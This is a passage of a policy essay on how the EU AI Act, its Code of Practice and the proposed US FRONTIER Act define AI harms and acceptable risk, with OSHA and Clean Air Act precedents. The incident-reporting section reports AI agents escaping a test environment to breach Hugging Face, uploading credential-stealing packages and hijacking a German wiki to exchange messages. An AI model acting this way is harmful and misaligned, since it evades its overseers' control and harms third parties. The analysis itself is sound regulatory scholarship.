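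The review also illustrates how officials can turn a question of values into one of evidence. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to the Commission's public consultation proposed further bans. Several respondents wanted to prohibit emotion recognition in migration, where it is classified as high-risk rather than banned. The Commission saw no immediate need, because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were failing to protect people's rights. Asking for evidence is a good way to avoid hasty bans, but someone who thinks that reading migrants' emotions is an affront to their dignity would not expect more data to settle the matter.

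### The 2026 additions

The Commission also examined 3,791 AI incidents that a public database had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. Some involved AI tools that produced sexual images of real people, including children. The existing bans did not cover these tools because they did not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

The European Union's legislature added two bans by amendment in July 2026. The first covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and the second covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a tool designed for either purpose. It also may not sell a general image generator without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the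 art and prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood.

If a generator refuses 999 out of 1,000 requests for sexual deepfakes, an official must still decide whether that is enough. That is a much narrower question than whether sexual deepfakes are a matter of AI safety, which the legislature has settled.

The amendments are some evidence that a legislature can keep its own list of harms up to date. In May 2025, most member states at a consultation meeting saw no need to change the list. The legislature adopted the new bans seven weeks after the Commission published its review, although it attached them to a bill that had been under negotiation since November 2025. Sexual deepfakes were probably an easy case, since few people defend making them. A ban on emotion recognition at borders would face opposition from governments that want to use it, and could take years.

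### Systemic risk

The EU added rules for general-purpose models to the Act after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 3 defines by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

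Unlike the American bills, the definition of systemic risk sets no threshold in deaths or money. Recital 110, in the AI Act's preamble, gives examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content. Almost any large social problem could count as a negative effect on "society as a whole".

The first condition is much narrower. Suppose thousands of employers use a frontier model to sort job applications, and it unfairly rejects older applicants. This affects fundamental rights on a large scale, but a less capable model could have done the same, so the risk may not be "specific to" the most advanced capabilities. Lawyers would include the case if they stressed the list of effects and exclude it if they stressed the first condition.

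The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold, but leaves it to a code of practice to specify which risks the developer must then look for.

### How experts wrote the list

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of the Code, and they worked on it for nine months with companies, civil society groups and other specialists. The Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The main dispute over the safety and security chapter was which risks every company would have to assess, and the drafters changed their answer several times.

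| Version | Main list of risks | Place of fundamental rights and society |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six systemic risks | The six included large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, December 2024 | A first tier that included nuclear risks and loss of oversight | A second tier of "additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | A short list of selected risks | Optional, including large-scale discrimination |
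| Final Code, July 2025 | Four specified risks | Companies must look for these risks, then judge whether they are systemic |

Civil society groups objected strongly to the optional list. In their *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants*, published by the 5Rights Foundation (2025) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), they argued that companies could withhold information about optional risks from the businesses that build on their models. They also warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had chosen to identify, and cited a news report that EU legislators had expressed "great concern" about the Code.

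CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticised the legal reasoning behind the change. The drafters had tied systemic risk so closely to the capabilities that distinguish the most advanced models that they excluded rights violations with other causes. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, complained that the draft was moving away from the spirit of the Act. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected to the selected risks in its comments, *EU AI Act*, and favoured attention to more immediate concerns over predictions about technology years ahead.

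In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They called the link to frontier capabilities the core of the Act's definition, and had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules. On this reading, the legislature had already narrowed the list and the chairs were only applying it. The critics' interpretation is also reasonable, since the same definition mentions fundamental rights and the preamble mentions discriminatory content. The Act's wording left this dispute for unelected experts to settle.

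The final Code is a compromise. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every company must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Companies must also list other possible risks, including those to fundamental rights and society, and analyse their nature and sources before deciding which are systemic. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives threats to critical sectors and to democratic processes as examples. This is stronger than the third draft, which made such risks optional. Still, a company can study discrimination, conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, and take the analysis no further, whereas it must analyse the risk of bioweapons regardless of its own view. Companies also write their own criteria for accepting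 the risk that remains.

The experts' list matters because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has enforcement powers. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* reports that the Office can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover and remove a model from the market. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Meta still has to obey the Act, so it could argue in court for a different understanding of systemic risk. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give such a code general validity across the EU.

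### Which incidents companies must report

Under Article 55 of the Act, a company whose model poses systemic risk must promptly tell the AI Office about any "serious incident". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that this duty depends entirely on one definition, which the legislature wrote for finished AI systems and never adapted to the models inside them. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

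- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

In July 2026, AI agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of whom took part in the attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed its models' role five days later.

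OpenAI also informed the AI Office, but it may not have had to. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there was no sign of a relevant breach of fundamental rights. LawAI explains that "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The item on fundamental rights omits the word "serious", though LawAI assumes that some seriousness is required. Read literally, the definition might cover a single unlawful hiring decision but not a break-in by hundreds of AI agents.

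The Commission has tried to close this gap through interpretation. Its guidelines on general-purpose models treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" as serious incidents, and the Code contains a similar rule. LawAI finds this interpretation persuasive because reporting is meant to keep regulators informed about systemic risks. However, neither document binds the courts. Separate draft guidance on serious incidents from the European Commission (2025) covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models.

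The uncertainty seems to affect what companies report. In May 2026, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and some of them tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and exchanged messages in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI filed a report, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* found it unclear which obligation the company was meeting. The Code gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Neither deadline clearly applies when agents do something nobody intended and cause no measurable harm.

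The Act also exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether the Act needed an update to cover models that escape during tests. LawAI thinks the duty could still apply in this case because the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on public sale during the incident.

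Few people would argue against telling a regulator for advanced AI about such a break-in, so the problem is the wording rather than a dispute about values. The legislature could fix it by listing reportable events, such as an escape from a test environment, whether or not harm follows. LawAI recommends a similar change to California's SB 53, whose reporting rules have the same weakness.

In the meantime, the Act's broad purposes let the Commission argue that a narrow reading would defeat the law's aim. But companies have to guess how far that argument will apply, and since August 2026 a wrong guess could lead to a fine.

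### Breadth without an order of priority

CSIS concluded that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current American state law. The Act covers both discrimination and damage to democracy, so it fits a definition of AI safety that includes them. But the more purposes a law has, the more conflicts between them officials have to resolve. The chairs of the Code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Even at that size, the unit would have to decide how many people should work on bioweapons and how many on discrimination, and the Act does not rank these risks.

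The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, so it is not an independent agency in Tucker's sense. Parliament can dismiss the Commission, which gives the office's choices some democratic backing, but the Commission also has to promote the use of AI in Europe. If the office were lenient with a European developer, it could cite the purpose of supporting innovation, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that it had neglected its duty.

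Article 5 avoids much of this difficulty because the legislature named particular practices and bargained over the exceptions. It did not need a narrow meaning of safety to do this, as Article 5 too protects rights and dignity as well as health. For systemic risk, the legislature instead named broad values and left others to decide which dangers mattered most. Banning particular practices only works when the legislature can describe them. It could describe sexual deepfakes in 2026, after thousands of people had made them, but nobody can yet describe every way a future model might cause a disaster. That is one reason the legislature wrote a general definition of systemic risk.

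## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A legislature could settle which harms count and still leave open how much risk of them to allow. Suppose a statute covered only mass death, and everyone agreed that a new model had a small chance of causing it. The regulator would still have to decide whether the chance was small enough. A rule that allowed no risk would ban almost every useful technology, and any other rule requires someone to choose a level.

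The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, sets an explicit test for acceptable risk. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. Catastrophic risk has nearly the same meaning as in California's SB 53. Government-licensed private assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), would apply the test. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls it "the benchmark for IVO assessment".

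The bill is not law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor. The bill is still worth following closely because it divides the decision about acceptable risk among a company, a private assessor and two officials.

### How the FRONTIER Act divides the decision

Under the bill, the developer makes the first value choice about how much risk is acceptable, and it still decides whether to release a model. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must publish a safety framework. It must explain what thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security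 would set minimum requirements for these frameworks and could perhaps rule out the laxest thresholds, but the bill gives this official no figure to start from.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending, must also hire an IVO. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a close reading of the bill, estimates that this duty covers about five companies. To become an IVO, an organisation submits a plan setting out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. Since acceptability means that benefits outweigh risks, a complete plan would need a way to compare the two. The applicant would have to propose how to value a death, whether a large disaster counts for more than many small ones, and how to treat probabilities that nobody can measure.

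The Under Secretary may license the applicant only after finding every element of its plan adequate. In approving the plan's methods, the Under Secretary also approves the values in them. The Under Secretary could impose one weighting on all IVOs by regulation, but nothing requires this, so two IVOs with different weightings could both hold licences. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the many other rules the Under Secretary would have to write. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that the commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, and that the bill provides no money for the job.

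The IVO reports at least every six months on whether the company's mitigation is acceptable and recommends corrections. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has a week to judge whether that is enough. Penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to a company that fails to hire an IVO, withholds records, skips a report or misrepresents the facts, but not to one that rejects the IVO's advice. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) found a similar gap in the June discussion draft, which did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's mitigation inadequate. The new bill calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close the gap, but the phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs.

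Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis to companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems. He slightly overstates the problem, because the IVO also weighs the costs and benefits. But he is right that a company could release a model after its IVO had found the risk unacceptable.

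Only the commerce secretary could then suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it within 72 hours, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that nothing obliges the secretary to act. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary can renew a final order after making a new finding. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so judges would mostly defer to the secretary on how much risk is too much.

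The secretary's test leaves out benefits. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, any model with a foreseeable and material chance of catastrophe already poses a present risk, so the secretary could suspend a model even if the IVO considered its benefits well worth the risk. A court might instead decide that "imminent" means the catastrophe itself must be close. In that case, a model with a small but constant risk might never qualify for an order, even if its benefits were trivial.

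The secretary is at least politically accountable. He or she answers to the president, and must send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders. The IVO is a private body that the company chooses and pays, and people could sue it over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

Supporters see private assessors as a strength. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that the bill sets one public standard and lets verifiers compete on methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Under that proposal, the government would set the objective and licensed private regulators would compete to achieve it. King also likes the flexibility, because today's technical standards would soon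 be out of date.

This division of labour makes sense if the government has set the objective. If Congress had fixed a maximum probability of disaster, verifiers could compete to measure the risk accurately and cheaply. If the test is whether benefits "outweigh" risks, a verifier could also compete by counting benefits generously, and companies would have reason to choose it. Bullock warned of a race to the bottom under an Illinois law that lets companies pay their auditors, though he thought federal licensing could prevent it. Licensing rules can probably catch bribery and incompetence, but it would be harder to revoke the licence of an honest IVO whose weighting of benefits and risks happened to suit its clients.

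### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model brings benefits worth $40 billion a year and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of helping to cause an epidemic that kills one million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year. Economists often value a prevented death by what people will pay, or what wages they will give up, for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. At $13 million per death, the expected cost is $13 billion a year. The benefits are about three times as large, so the model passes a cost-benefit test.

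A second IVO thinks a disaster that kills a million people is worse than a million scattered deaths, because it could also bring down hospitals and governments. It therefore gives large disasters four times the weight, which raises the cost to $52 billion, so the model fails. Someone else might cap the yearly chance of a disaster that size at 1 in 10,000. The model's risk is ten times that, so it would fail however large its benefits were.

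Each rule faces reasonable objections. The unweighted sum would let a company increase the chance of disaster if it provided enough convenience to enough customers. Giving disasters extra weight can mean saving fewer people overall. The cap has a more severe version of the same problem. If the $40 billion consisted of roughly 3,000 lives saved each year by better medical care, the cap would give up those lives to avoid 1,000 expected deaths.

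Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the bill requires IVOs to consider probability and magnitude without specifying how to combine them, so its wording seems to allow both the weighted and the unweighted calculation. The cap fits the wording less well because it ignores benefits, though a company could adopt one in its own framework.

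The next question is how much the result depends on the probability.

| Yearly chance of one million deaths | Expected cost | Cost with fourfold weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $130 billion | $520 billion | Fails under all three rules |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13 billion | $52 billion | Passes only without the extra weight |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.3 billion | $5.2 billion | Passes under all three rules |
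| 1 in 100,000 | $0.13 billion | $0.52 billion | Passes under all three rules |

The model passes the unweighted test if the chance is no higher than about 1 in 325. The limit is 1 in 1,300 with the extra weight and 1 in 10,000 under the cap. The choice of rule therefore matters only if the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 325. This supports the view that facts can settle most disputes about safety, because good evidence would often show that a model's chance is outside that range.

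Experts disagree far more widely than that. Their estimates of existential catastrophe run from effectively zero to 99%. Those estimates do not belong in the table because they concern a different event over a longer period, but estimates for the epidemic could easily spread over all four rows. An IVO would have to decide whom to believe, or how to combine the estimates. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If the IVO uses the average, about 1 in 270, the expected cost is about $48 billion and the model fails. If it uses the middle estimate, 1 in 1,000, the model passes. Statisticians can defend either method, but the average gives more influence to the most worried expert, so the choice is partly about how cautious to be.

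The benefits are just as open to argument. The bill does not define "anticipated benefits", so it is unclear whether they include the company's profits or a national advantage over China. It is also unclear what to compare them with. If a rival's existing model already provides $30 billion of the same benefits, the new one adds only $10 billion. That is less than its expected cost, so it fails even the most lenient of the three rules.

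Companies often treat risk in this comparative way, asking how much danger a model adds to a baseline such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. The FRONTIER Act has a related weakness because it judges developers one at a time. If ten companies each release a model like the one in the example, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such epidemic is about 1 in 100 a year. The combined benefits of $400 billion would still exceed the expected cost of $130 billion. But many voters might refuse a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a million deaths whatever the benefits, and nothing in the bill requires anyone to consider the total risk.

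### When some people bear the risk and others get the benefit

The example so far adds everyone's gains and losses together. Suppose most of the $40 billion goes to customers and shareholders in rich countries, while the epidemic would mainly kill people in countries with few hospitals. The totals are the same, so the model still passes. The usual defence is that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the bill doesn't require them to, and people who die can't be compensated.

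Putting a price on lives can make this worse. People in poor countries pay less to reduce their risk of dying because they have less money. If an IVO therefore valued each of their lives at $1 million, the expected cost would fall from $13 billion to $1 billion, and the model would look more acceptable because its victims were poor. An IVO could avoid this by valuing every life equally, which is also a value choice, but a better one. It could also give extra weight to risks to people who get nothing in return. A patient who takes a dangerous drug hopes it will cure them, whereas someone who has never used the model would be exposed to its risks for other people's benefit.

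Tucker would leave value choices to elected politicians. That works less well here, because the foreigners who would die in the epidemic cannot vote out an American president who accepts too much risk.

### Other rules for setting the level

Some industries set fixed limits on the probability of failure. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator also uses numerical limits. A fixed limit puts the value choice into one number that legislators can set and voters can read, but applying it requires a trustworthy estimate of the risk. Aircraft engineers can test parts and draw on a long record of flights. Nobody has a comparable record of epidemics that AI helped to start, so an AI company could comply by choosing an optimistic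 estimate.

Another approach is to require companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Suppose a safeguard costing $500 million a year would halve the chance of the epidemic in the example. It would prevent 500 expected deaths a year, a benefit valued at $6.5 billion. That duty would almost certainly require the safeguard, but the FRONTIER Act's test would let the company skip it, because the model passes without it. This seems a serious gap in the bill, since the models with the largest benefits would have the least need for safeguards to pass.

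The duty still depends on the estimate of risk. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the same safeguard would prevent five expected deaths, a benefit valued at $65 million, but would cost nearly eight times that. Someone must also decide how much cost is unreasonable, and what to do if a model remains very dangerous after the company has done everything practicable. Regulators therefore often combine the duty with an upper limit, above which no benefit can justify the risk.

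A legislature could instead require companies to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, which would change who loses when nobody knows whether it is safe. In a hearing on a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, so the model stays available if the evidence is too weak. Under an approval system, the company would have to supply the evidence, and the model would stay off the market if that evidence were too weak. That delay would also harm people, since in the example each month without the model costs about $3.3 billion in lost benefits, some of which could be medical.

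Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes mandatory vetting of frontier models, through either IVOs or CAISI, the federal centre that already tests them. Third Way denies wanting to give the government a standing veto, but the vetting will matter only if somebody can refuse a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an OpenAI proposal, suggests that with only about five frontier developers, assessments by the government could be faster and more independent than those by a new private industry. The government would then decide how much risk is acceptable, though it would need enough staff to keep up with every release.

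### What companies and the EU Code do now

Most developers do not state how much risk they accept. They use capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do certain things, such as give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues explain that these thresholds stand in for risk without measuring it. The thresholds tend to neglect outside factors, such as how many people want to make a weapon and what else they would need. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right danger but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

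*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. The assessors wanted a maximum probability and severity for each kind of risk. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage reached hundreds of billions of dollars. But it had not linked its capability thresholds to that definition or specified how likely such harm could be before it would hold a model back. A company's definition of disaster can also differ greatly from a legislature's, since an attack that killed 500 people would be well above California's threshold and below OpenAI's.

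A few companies come closer to the FRONTIER Act's test. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta assesses benefits alongside risks, and Anthropic weighs the two when it sets deployment standards. They also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that nobody can price. The worked example supports that view, but ignoring benefits is not necessarily better. A company that refuses to compare risks and benefits openly will probably still compare them informally when it decides whether to release a model.

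The EU's Code of Practice also lets companies set the level of acceptable risk. Under its fourth commitment, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories specify their own criteria for accepting systemic risks, determine whether the risks are acceptable and decide whether to proceed. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, they must also describe these criteria and estimate when their models might exceed the highest risk tiers. A regulator can then at least see which criteria a company has chosen and whether it later relaxes them.

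The Code also requires a safety margin, which must allow for models that improve after testing, tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do, and users who get around safeguards. If a company accepted a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster and chose a tenfold margin, its tests would need to indicate a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000. But the company chooses both numbers, and it need not use numbers at all. The Code accepts a label such as "moderate" as well as a range of probabilities and losses in euros. Two companies could use "moderate" for probabilities that differ a hundredfold.

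Recent proposals would make the judgement more explicit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. It proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams that link the probabilities of related events. For instance, a network could link the chance that a model writes working malware to the chance that an attack succeeds. An outsider could then trace an estimate back to its assumptions and update it as evidence arrives, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

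The US government's voluntary guidance is stricter than the FRONTIER Act. The risk framework published by NIST, the federal standards agency, advises developers to stop safely when "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. Taken literally, this would halt the model in the worked example, which the bill's test would allow. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) builds on that guidance and tells companies to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. It also cites a rule against deploying a model whose severe risks cannot be reduced with "sufficiently high confidence". Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether deciding how much confidence is sufficient is a technical matter.

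### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgements as part of their work, and not only as citizens who care about its results. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People reasonably demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that their first chain reaction would not run out of control, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

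An IVO would be in much the same position. Suppose its testers spend 200 hours trying to get help with a pathogen from a model, and fail. They could report that the safeguards work or ask for another 200 hours. If they stop too early, people may die, and if they go on too long, they delay a useful model. They can't learn from more data how to weigh these two mistakes, yet the bill asks the IVO to judge whether the mitigation is adequate.

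The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do about it. By this reasoning, an IVO should report, for example, that the yearly chance of disaster is probably between 1 in 500 and 1 in 20,000, and explain why. A politician would then decide whether to allow the model.

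Rudner had anticipated this answer. A scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one, and has had to decide that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. The testers also had to choose which attacks to try and which experts to consult. Most of these choices are much smaller than the choice between the three rules in the worked example, and other experts can check them. If IVOs reported the whole range and did not reduce it to a single score, Jeffrey's division of labour would leave them mainly with small value choices, which Tucker's tests allow.

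The FRONTIER Act could adopt this division with fairly modest changes. IVOs would report ranges and show which rules a model passed, and the commerce secretary would choose the rule and defend it in public. Secretaries might not welcome the change, because after a disaster, pointing to an expert's approval is easier than defending their own choice.

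## How older safety laws handled vague mandates

Legislatures gave regulators vague safety duties long before anyone proposed regulating AI. American officials have regulated workplace poisons under the phrase "safe or healthful", reactor accidents under "adequate protection", and smog under "adequate margin of safety". None of these phrases specifies how much risk is too much, yet the agencies function and the courts have upheld their mandates. If the argument against a single AI safety mandate would also condemn these laws, which most people accept, its standard for statutes may be too high.

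### The benzene case

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the US secretary of labor set workplace standards through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). A standard must be "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". For toxic substances, the secretary must also choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material impairment of health, even after a working lifetime of exposure.

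Congress reached this wording by compromise. An early version would have protected workers from "any" impairment, and Senator Peter Dominick asked what employers in Florida were supposed to do about mosquitoes. The final text refers to "material" impairment and emphasizes feasibility more, but the senators never agreed on what feasibility meant.

In 1978 OSHA used these powers to cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene is an ingredient of fuels, solvents and plastics, and it causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA had little direct evidence of harm at ten parts per million. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and so to set the lowest limit that industries could survive. The rule required about $266 million in investment and reduced exposure for about 35,000 workers. First-year costs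 were $1,390 per worker in rubber factories, while refineries that made benzene faced costs of about $82,000 per worker.

The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, although no single line of reasoning won a majority. Stevens (1980) wrote the plurality opinion, the one with the most support on the winning side, in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", because people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Before tightening a limit, OSHA therefore had to show that the existing one more likely than not left workers facing a "significant risk" of material harm, which it had not tried to do.

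Stevens gave two examples to illustrate what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. The second risk is a million times larger, and he left OSHA to decide which risks in between were significant.

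The disputed estimate for benzene fell inside that gap. An industry witness had calculated that exposure under the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or about one chance in 2,000 for each worker over a 45-year career. OSHA rejected the estimate as unreliable, and the plurality never decided whether a risk of that size would be significant.

Stevens conceded in a footnote that a finding of significance "will be based largely on policy considerations". He agreed on this with Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote for the four dissenters that facts can be used to measure a risk but not to settle whether people should tolerate it. They agreed on little else. Marshall accused the plurality of inventing a test that Congress had not enacted, and pointed out that about 14,500 people a year had been dying from workplace conditions before the Act. He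 thought that requiring proof of significance would leave workers in danger whenever science could not measure the risk.

OSHA had also been making value choices while claiming that the Act left it none. It exempted petrol stations, which had more than 795,000 employees, and required no medical examinations below half a part per million, largely because the benefits did not justify the cost. OSHA would not have made either choice if it had believed it had to remove every feasible risk.

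Justice William Rehnquist voted against OSHA for a different reason. He thought Congress had avoided a hard choice between weighing lives against industrial resources and protecting life at any cost short of ruining an industry, because the choice was too divisive. He called the feasibility requirement "a legislative mirage, appearing to some Members but not to others". He would have struck down the clause on toxic substances as it applied to those with no known or achievable safe level, so that elected politicians would have to decide. No other justice joined his opinion, which is close to Tucker's objection to delegating big value choices.

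### What happened to "significant risk"

OSHA did the missing analysis and in 1987 adopted a limit of one part per million, the same limit the Court had rejected. Since then, it has usually treated a one-in-a-thousand risk of death over a working life as clearly significant. That threshold came from a judge's illustration, and neither Congress nor the Court had chosen it as a rule.

The Supreme Court also settled whether OSHA must compare costs with benefits. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust, it agreed with the labor secretary that Congress had already struck that balance in the Act. Once OSHA finds that a toxic substance poses a significant risk, it must reduce the risk as far as is feasible. This rule is usable, and it can restrain the agency as well as direct it. According to a Justice Department brief, OSHA applied the test to cottonseed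 mills and found too little evidence of significant risk to justify lower limits on dust.

But the test has been slow to apply. In 1989 OSHA tried to update its limits for 428 substances at once. A federal appeals court threw out all the new limits in 1992 because OSHA had not shown separately that each substance posed a significant risk. Many of OSHA's limits still date from 1971. The mandate survived in court, but it may not adequately protect workers exposed to those substances.

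### Clean air and the intelligible principle

Under the US Constitution, Congress may delegate rulemaking power only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one. The plurality in the benzene case cited the 1935 decisions as a reason to read the workplace law narrowly, so it did not rule on whether the broad reading was constitutional.

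The Court faced the constitutional question more directly in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common air pollutants to the level "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". Scientists had not found a level below which ozone, a main component of smog, was certain to be harmless. Only a limit of zero would have removed the risk, and that would have closed much of American industry. In 1997 the EPA chose 0.08 parts per million. A lower court held that the agency had no principle for choosing that limit, since every argument for 0.08 over a higher limit also supported a limit below 0.08.

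The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that "requisite" means sufficient but not more than necessary, and that this was enough guidance. Congress did not have to provide a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much. But he added that an agency with more power needs more guidance. Congress could let the EPA define "country elevators" (a kind of grain store) without any direction, but it had to give substantial guidance on air standards that affect the whole economy.

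Whitman strongly supports the view that a legislature may let officials decide how much risk is acceptable. However, the Clean Air Act gives officials more direction than a bare duty to keep the air safe would. It concerns public health, and the Court held that it forbids the EPA to consider costs when setting these standards, so Congress had already made one very large value choice itself.

Regulators still have a substantial choice left to make. Under the same statutory wording, the EPA lowered the ozone limit to 0.075 parts per million in 2008 and to 0.070 in 2015. New studies explain part of the change, but in 2008 the agency's scientific advisers had already recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070, and the EPA's administrator, who had read the same research, chose a weaker one.

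### The challenge to the workplace mandate

Allstates Refractory Contractors, a company that OSHA supervises, later challenged the workplace law itself, arguing that a power to set any safety standard that is "reasonably necessary or appropriate" is a power to legislate. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Allstates Refractory Contractors v. Su*, the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court rejected this argument in August 2023 after reviewing the Act's history and more than fifty years of regulation under it. One of the three judges dissented.

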